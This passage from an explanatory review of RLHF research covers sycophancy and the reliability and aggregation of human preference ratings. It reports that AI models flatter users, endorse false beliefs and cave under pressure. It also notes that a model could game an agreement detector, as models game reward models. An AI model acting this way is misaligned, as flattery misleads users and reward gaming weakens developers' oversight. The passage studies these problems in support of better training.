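The penalty λ applies only to prompts that contain a false belief, so the model can still agree with users who are right. The researchers derive the smallest penalty that stops RLHF from making the model endorse false beliefs more often. They prove that, among all policies that avoid this increase, the one their method produces stays closest to the result of ordinary RLHF. In the worked example, the smallest penalty is 1 point, which cancels the reward gap and leaves the share of endorsing answers at 30%. The method does not remove the sycophancy that was there before RLHF.

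Despite the proof, the penalty may still be hard to apply, because the training system must detect that the user's belief is false and that the answer endorses it, even if only by leaving out an objection. A model could also learn to exploit errors in the agreement detector, just as it exploits errors in a reward model. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty in training, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting a similar agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

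### A better reward can reduce sycophancy

RLHF can also make models less sycophantic if the reward favors corrections. If corrections earned 1 point more than endorsing answers in the example, training at β = 1 would cut the endorsing share from 30% to about 14%. OpenAI's account fits this, since the company believed its primary reward had been restraining sycophancy before the update.

Sharma and colleagues found that optimizing for human preferences had mixed effects on sycophancy. Choosing answers with Claude 2's reward model reduced two kinds: repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, and changing a factual answer to suit the user. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated users' mistakes about poems more often, and its feedback became more biased towards the user's opinion. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human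 preferences were not the only source.

The reward model selected less sycophantic answers when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the conversation it judged.

To test the effect of instructions in training, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train copies of Llama 3.2 3B, with another language model scoring the answers against a written rubric. They picked 20 values they considered likely to encourage sycophancy. For each, one rubric rewarded the value and another rewarded its opposite. The rubric for supportiveness, for instance, rewarded answers that validated the user's views. After training, models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average when the rubric rewarded the value and in 36.9% when it rewarded the opposite.

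Among 20 randomly chosen values, rewarding some produced more inappropriate agreement than rewarding their opposites, while rewarding others, such as realistic expectations or clinical precision, produced less. The experiment supports the view that it matters which values are rewarded, but the differences were modest and came from one small model.

A good reward is harder to specify for the behaviour that caused concern in GPT-4o. Developers have no answer key for whether a model should encourage someone to act on their anger, so they still depend on the judgement of raters, users or other models.

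### Have later models improved?

Measurements from 2026 do not show steady improvement across the industry. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and counted the arguments for and against the user's initial leaning. Every model gave more arguments for that leaning than against it. Models released since 2024 showed a small upward trend that was not statistically significant. Sycophantic advice was not always harmful, though. In their main experiment, talking to the ordinary chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings on average, probably because it also gave them useful information.

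*The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that the average sycophancy score of Google's models rose from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. Gemini 3.0's score was not significantly different from Gemini 2.0's.

Differences between models are much larger than these changes. In a separate test of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found rates of inappropriate agreement from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a short profile of the user before the question raised the rate in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. OpenAI had said that memory sometimes worsened sycophancy, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. These results make a broad effect more plausible, but the profiles and questions were artificial.

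Newer models still give way in longer conversations. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user put pressure on eight models over five exchanges. Failure rates on the sycophancy test ranged from 26.2% of conversations (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash), with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. Almost all the failures came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed most of them. The researchers favoured scenarios that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, failed, so the rates do not estimate how often sycophancy occurs in everyday use.

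A system prompt telling the models to put accuracy first cut sycophancy failures to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But it also made their replies colder. In conversations that tested whether a model acknowledged the user's feelings and circumstances, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A prompt asking for both accuracy and warmth avoided this problem and cut Gemini's sycophancy failures to 24.9%, although Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned that prompt on their own scoring rules.

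Whether a model has improved also depends on the test's definition of sycophancy. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) cites two benchmarks that ranked the same models in opposite orders. Gemini was the most sycophantic on SycEval, which mainly measures explicit agreement with factual claims, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures subtler ways of protecting a user's self-image.

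## Rating experiments: unstable judgements and what averaging them loses

Developers who use RLHF usually assume that a rating measures what someone prefers and that disagreement between raters is error that averages out, but either assumption can fail. Raters with no settled view still have to answer, and their answers carry little information. Raters may also hold settled views that conflict, in which case averaging determines whose view prevails. Researchers have recently run experiments to test how stable individual ratings are, while much of the work on conflicting views is mathematical.

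### Do people give the same rating twice?

People answer survey questions even when they have no opinion. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that many people gave nearly random answers on some political issues when interviewers repeated a question months later.

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for similar instability in two datasets of scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful it would be to answer various requests. The researchers chose these datasets because most others rarely show a rater the same item twice. They called two ratings inconsistent if the same person gave similar items scores at least 15 points apart.

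By this measure, 20% of the PRISM pairs (136 of 683) and 36% of the PluriHarms pairs (240 of 673) were inconsistent, but both figures probably overstate the problem. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs involved identical answers, so some of the gaps in the other pairs may reflect real differences between answers. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of requests, and in four of them one request was worse than the other. In about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the rater had scored the worse request more than 15 points higher, which the researchers counted as correct in a later analysis.

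Exact repeats are better evidence of unstable judgement. In 44 PRISM cases, one person's scores for the same answer from the same model differed by 15 to 90 points. One participant scored a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of the 44 cases to raters having no real preference, and another 14 to raters weighing different considerations each time, such as whether a neutral answer is balanced or evasive.

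These explanations are the researchers' interpretations, since nobody asked the raters for their reasons. The surrounding conversation may also have differed between occasions. The researchers selected only cases with large gaps, so the 44 cases don't show how often people score a repeated item consistently.

PluriHarms gives a better idea of how often raters are inconsistent, because three of its seven pairs make the same request in different words. Raters scored the two versions within 15 points 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The average scores for those two requests also differed by 15 points, so part of the inconsistency was a shared reaction to the wording. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and some raters may have seen a real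 difference.

### Do inconsistent raters change the majority view?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and shifted mean ratings by about 13 points. These figures use another definition of inconsistency. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

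inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected for the same number of the rater's scores picked at random

A low ratio means that the rater gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme. The ratio doesn't measure whether the rater would give the same scores next week. A rater who carefully distinguishes mild from serious requests about privacy will get a high ratio, while one who considers every such request very harmful will get a low one.

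Raters with ratios below the median gave scores 13.19 points higher, on average, than those above it. If both groups gave equally many ratings, removing the less consistent raters, those above the median, would raise the overall mean by about half that gap, or 6.6 points.

The researchers simulated panels of five raters and labelled a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Drawing panels from only the more consistent half of the raters, rather than from all of them, changed the label for 17 prompts, and drawing from only the less consistent half changed it for 11. It is unclear how the 18.6% follows from these counts.

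The results show that the choice of raters matters, since one half was noticeably stricter than the other, but they are weaker evidence that the stricter half was more reliable. Filtering raters by this ratio would produce a stricter reward model, but Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it would be better. Developers also could not easily screen raters for the ratio in advance, because demographic and psychological traits barely predicted it.

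### Failing to notice a swapped answer

In choice-blindness experiments, researchers secretly replace what a person chose and see whether the person notices. In the original version, people picked the more attractive of two faces, and most then explained their choice while looking at the face they had rejected. Wu (2026) tried this in *Aligning to Illusions* with 50 online workers who compared chatbot answers.

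Each participant judged 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. For ten of the pairs, the next page showed a single answer labelled as the participant's choice, which the participant had to justify. For four of those ten, the answer shown was the one the participant had rejected.

Participants reported 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen an answer that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. The page then swapped in the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

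This does not show that the original choices were arbitrary. Participants had briefly read two unfamiliar texts and then saw only one, without its original label or position. They may have forgotten which text was which, assumed the page was right, or not wanted to complain. The scoring was also strict, since criticising the displayed answer did not count as noticing the swap. Nine participants who had reported no swaps described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

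Many participants seem to have remembered why they chose an answer, even if they did not report the swap. In 69 of the 200 justifications, the reasons matched the answer the participant had originally chosen. In 42 they matched the swapped answer, and another 71 were too vague to match either. (Language models did most of this sorting.)

In ordinary data collection, the platform records the choice and nobody swaps the answers, so failing to notice a swap would not corrupt the label. A more direct test would give people the same comparison again later, which Wu leaves for future work. Participants in the experiment agreed with the preferences recorded in HH-RLHF only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and this result is more relevant to label quality. Many of these comparisons were probably close, or the original labels were unreliable.

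### How many wrong labels can a reward model absorb?

Some wrong labels do little harm if they are random. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and that a share ε of the labels is reversed at random. The recorded share for A is then:

0.7 · (1 − ε) + 0.3 · ε

When 20% of the labels are reversed (ε = 0.2), A still wins 62% of the recorded comparisons. Its lead in the Bradley-Terry model falls from 0.85 points to 0.49, but it stays ahead as long as fewer than half of the labels are reversed.

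Wu found a similar pattern when training reward models on HH-RLHF with randomly chosen labels reversed. For a model with 86 million parameters, reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy on test comparisons by 0.9 points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5 points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of labels were reversed. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the gap halved at about 33%. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss that the training signal had weakened substantially.

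Systematic errors did more damage. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Wu argues that raters' choices are least stable on close pairs. But this test reversed every label on those pairs, while a rater who guessed would get about half of them right. The study's evidence that weak preferences are easier to overwrite also came from language models, not people.

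Replacing raters with language models may not give more stable judgements. Wu calmly told 15 models that they had chosen the answer they had in fact rejected. Nine models almost never accepted this, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. When Wu instead disagreed with their choice and urged them to reconsider, the median model changed its choice 91% of the time.

### Crowdworkers and experts

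Even if each rater is consistent, the labels may depend on whom a developer hires. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) used MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of answers from six models, to compare crowdworkers with experts. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair and could call it a tie.

The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of the pairs, which makes an expert "majority" hard to define. Depending on how Jha broke ties, the experts and crowdworkers named opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of pairs. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers also agreed with each other. The experts and crowdworkers gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%.

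Expertise may not explain the disagreement. If all raters were alike and each had an 82% chance of choosing the better answer, two pairs of raters who agreed internally would still choose different answers about 9% of the time. MultiPref had only two raters of each kind per item, so it can't show how often a second pair of experts would have contradicted the first.

Despite these disagreements, both groups ranked the six models in the same order. Changing the group typically moved a model's win rate by about 2 points, which is usually too little to change the order if the models are far apart. Assuming evenly spaced win rates, Jha estimates that changing the raters would reorder at least two models 28% of the time on a list of six, 86% of the time on a list of ten and almost always on a list of twenty.

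Stable rankings are therefore little evidence of how reliable the individual labels that a reward model trains on are. The choice of raters also affects how closely automatic judges appear to agree with humans. Three language models agreed with the crowdworkers 4 to 7 points more often than with the experts.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 independent ratings per example for open-ended requests, where people can reasonably want different things. Reward models and language-model judges matched human ratings less well on answers that divided the raters, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. A single score can't match every rater when they want different things, so a more accurate reward model would not fully remove this problem.

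### How averaging can change the winner

Suppose raters disagree about three answers to the same prompt. Sixty per cent rank them A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. If every rater judges every pair, the win rates are:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority of raters can prefer answer A to each of the other answers even though answer B has the highest average win rate. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof that a Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by average win rate if the comparisons are balanced and each answer can receive any score. Under those conditions, the model ranks B above A. Ranking by average win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule.

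In this example, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put B 0.31 points above A, which implies that 58% of raters prefer B, although only 40% do. If the starting model writes A and B equally often, RLHF with a KL coefficient of 0.1 then makes B about 21 times as likely as A.

Without C, A leads by 0.41 points and becomes about 58 times as likely as B. Adding C reverses the result, even though nobody changes their opinion of A and B and nobody ranks C first. This could easily happen in practice, because C might be a slightly worse paraphrase of B, and language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but developers have to decide how similar two answers must be to count as duplicates.

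The order of the training steps also matters. If developers replace the votes on each pair with a single majority label before fitting the reward model, A comes first because it wins both of its contests. This replacement changes the voting rule, even though it looks like data cleaning.

Neither answer is clearly the right choice. B is a compromise that nobody ranks last, while 40% of raters rank A last. Which answer benefits people more on average depends on how strongly they feel, which the comparisons do not record. The table shows two possible sets of values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

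| | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case: the 60% | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| First case: the 40% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| First case: average | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Second case: the 60% | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second case: the 40% | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Second case: average | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.36 |

If raters always choose the answer they value more, both cases produce the same comparisons, even though B is much better on average in the first case and A in the second.

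### Why comparisons can't explain a disagreement

When raters split evenly between two answers, each may be choosing at random, half may firmly prefer one answer and half the other, or they may have no preference and choose only because the form requires it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no number of anonymous two-way choices can distinguish these explanations, though two other kinds of question can.

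| Explanation | Two raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, disagrees | Chooses "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Firm split | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| No preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

When raters split between two answers, they may have firm but different preferences, be choosing at random, or have no preference. Repeating the question to the same raters shows whether the split is firm, and a "no preference" option identifies those who don't mind either way. Developers can average out random choices, personalise answers when the split is firm, and ask for more detail when raters have no preference.

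Saravanan and colleagues tested their estimates only on simulated data. They also assume that only a rater's underlying preference links their two answers. But a rater who remembers the first answer may repeat it and appear more certain than they are.

Anonymous comparisons can also hide which groups of raters exist. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50 to 50. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Everyone's second choice is B in the first population and A in the second. A developer looking for an acceptable compromise would need to know which population they had, but couldn't work that out from the pairwise totals.

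Sources differ on how much more information is needed. Raheja and Pochhi report that developers need rankings of at least three answers to identify hidden types of rater. Halpern and colleagues cite results in which two comparisons from the same person are enough, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured. Both approaches require several judgements from the same person. In the example above, asking the same rater to compare A with B and then B with C would distinguish the two populations.

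DPO has the same limitation, because it trains on the same comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that when data is anonymous, standard estimation methods can't recover how much raters differ, but that pairs of judgements by the same person make this possible. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes related work that recommends a third response option or other richer feedback.

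### Perfect comparisons can still miss the best strategy

Comparisons can mislead even if raters never disagree or make mistakes. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, proved this for a simplified language model that has learned several strategies in pretraining. Post-training only teaches the model when to use each strategy, and the model can't always tell in advance which one is best for a question.

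Suppose a model can either answer directly or check its work first. On two of every three questions, both answers are right, but the direct one is easier to read, so it is worth 1.0 and the checked one 0.9. On the third question, the direct answer is wrong and worth 0, while the checked answer is still worth 0.9. Direct answers win two-thirds of the comparisons, but their average value is 0.67, compared with 0.9 for checked answers.

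If the direct answer to the third question were worth 0.8 instead of 0, the direct strategy would have the higher average (0.93). The comparisons would be the same in both cases, so collecting more of them would not help determine which strategy has the higher average.

The general proof treats each question as a voter and each strategy as a candidate. For any pretrained model and any method that learns only from comparisons, there is some measure of quality on which the trained model falls well short of the best achievable result. In the worst case, the ratio of the best achievable quality to the trained model's quality grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons collected during training, so it is a different problem from over-optimisation of an imperfect reward model.

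The proof does not show how large the loss usually is, because it uses a measure of quality chosen to make the method fail. Zhao and colleagues offer some evidence that the problem occurs in practice. For each of 50 reasoning questions, they found two correct answers, one of which included a check of its own steps. Gemini 2.0 Pro, as the rater, usually preferred the one without the check. Human raters might have chosen differently, and preferring the shorter solution is reasonable when the model has answered correctly. The preference does harm only on other questions, where checking would have prevented a mistake.

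Collecting a modest number of numerical scores can repair much of the loss. Zhao and colleagues cite a method that keeps the worst-case ratio below a fixed limit, however many strategies there are. The number of scores it needs grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. Raters could, for instance, flag especially bad answers or say how much better one answer is than another. But the scores have to measure real quality, which is difficult for tasks such as planning a trip or writing a research report.

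### Alternatives to a single average

Separate reward models for individual raters or groups avoid forcing one compromise on everyone. They make sense if people hold stable views and a personalised answer harms nobody else. But Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a model fitted to someone without stable preferences will mostly learn noise. It could also learn to favour answers that agree with that person. Some choices, such as whether to help with a dangerous request, affect other people, so developers can't leave them entirely to each user.

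Richer feedback helps with several of the problems above. Rankings and repeated questions can reveal groups among raters, a "no preference" option can reveal indifference, and numerical scores can record strength of feeling. But scores can be inconsistent, as when one PRISM participant gave the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. Halpern and colleagues mention that the time a rater takes to decide may also indicate how strong a preference is.

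Developers can also choose a different voting rule. Nash learning from human feedback uses comparisons between answers instead of a single score for each one, and aims for a model whose answers hold up best against those of any alternative model. In the example with A, B and C, without a KL penalty, the resulting model would always give A, because A beats each of the others. If preferences form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A by equal margins, the model would give each answer a third of the time.

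Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compared this method with RLHF. They assume that people value answers between 0 and 1 and that the chance of choosing one answer over another is sigmoid(s · difference in value). A larger s means that people choose the answer they value more with greater consistency. If each person gives one comparison, then for some populations every method falls short of the best possible average value by a factor of at least:

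(s / 2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

With s = 5, people prefer an answer worth 0.2 more than the alternative 73% of the time. The factor is then about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best achievable average. For large s, Nash learning comes close to the best possible guarantee, while the worst case for RLHF is at least about twice as bad. If training must also keep the model close to its starting point, the worst case grows exponentially with s for RLHF but not for Nash learning.

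These guarantees cover the worst-case populations, and RLHF can do better in a particular case. Nash learning protects majorities, so it can pick an answer with a lower average value when the minority cares more. In the first set of values above, it picks A, which averages 0.60, while the average-based ranking picks B, which averages 0.94.

Written principles preserve reasons and conditions that comparisons omit. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed instructions that 1,500 PRISM participants from 75 countries wrote for an imagined AI model. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. Many participants distinguished what a model should do by default from what it should do on request, which people can't express by choosing between two answers.

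The instructions also show why principles don't end disagreement. Some people who wanted truthfulness meant claims with sources, others meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views included. Participants also disagreed about how human-like a model should be and how strict its safeguards should be. A developer who writes one set of principles for everyone still has to choose between these views. The participants were English-speaking online workers who wrote about 40 words each, and two researchers who classified a sample of the answers agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate.

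### When averaging works

Averaging works well when most disagreement between raters is error. If each rater independently has a 70% chance of picking the better answer, a majority of five raters picks it about 84% of the time, and larger panels are right more often. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than the other, as in many ordinary comparisons. In such cases, a separate model for each rater would have less data to learn from and would not represent any real difference in values.

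If the 70% instead reflects a stable division of opinion, larger panels only make the majority more certain to win. The same agreement rate can result from random error or from stable disagreement. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which would happen if each rater independently made the wrong choice 16% of the time, or if every rater were perfectly consistent but a 16% minority dissented on each comparison.

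Repeating some comparisons would help to tell these two cases apart. Raters would agree with their own earlier choices only about 73% of the time in the first case, and always in the second. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between so that raters are less likely to remember their answers. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items, at 50 cents a rating, would add $250 to a $5,000 project.
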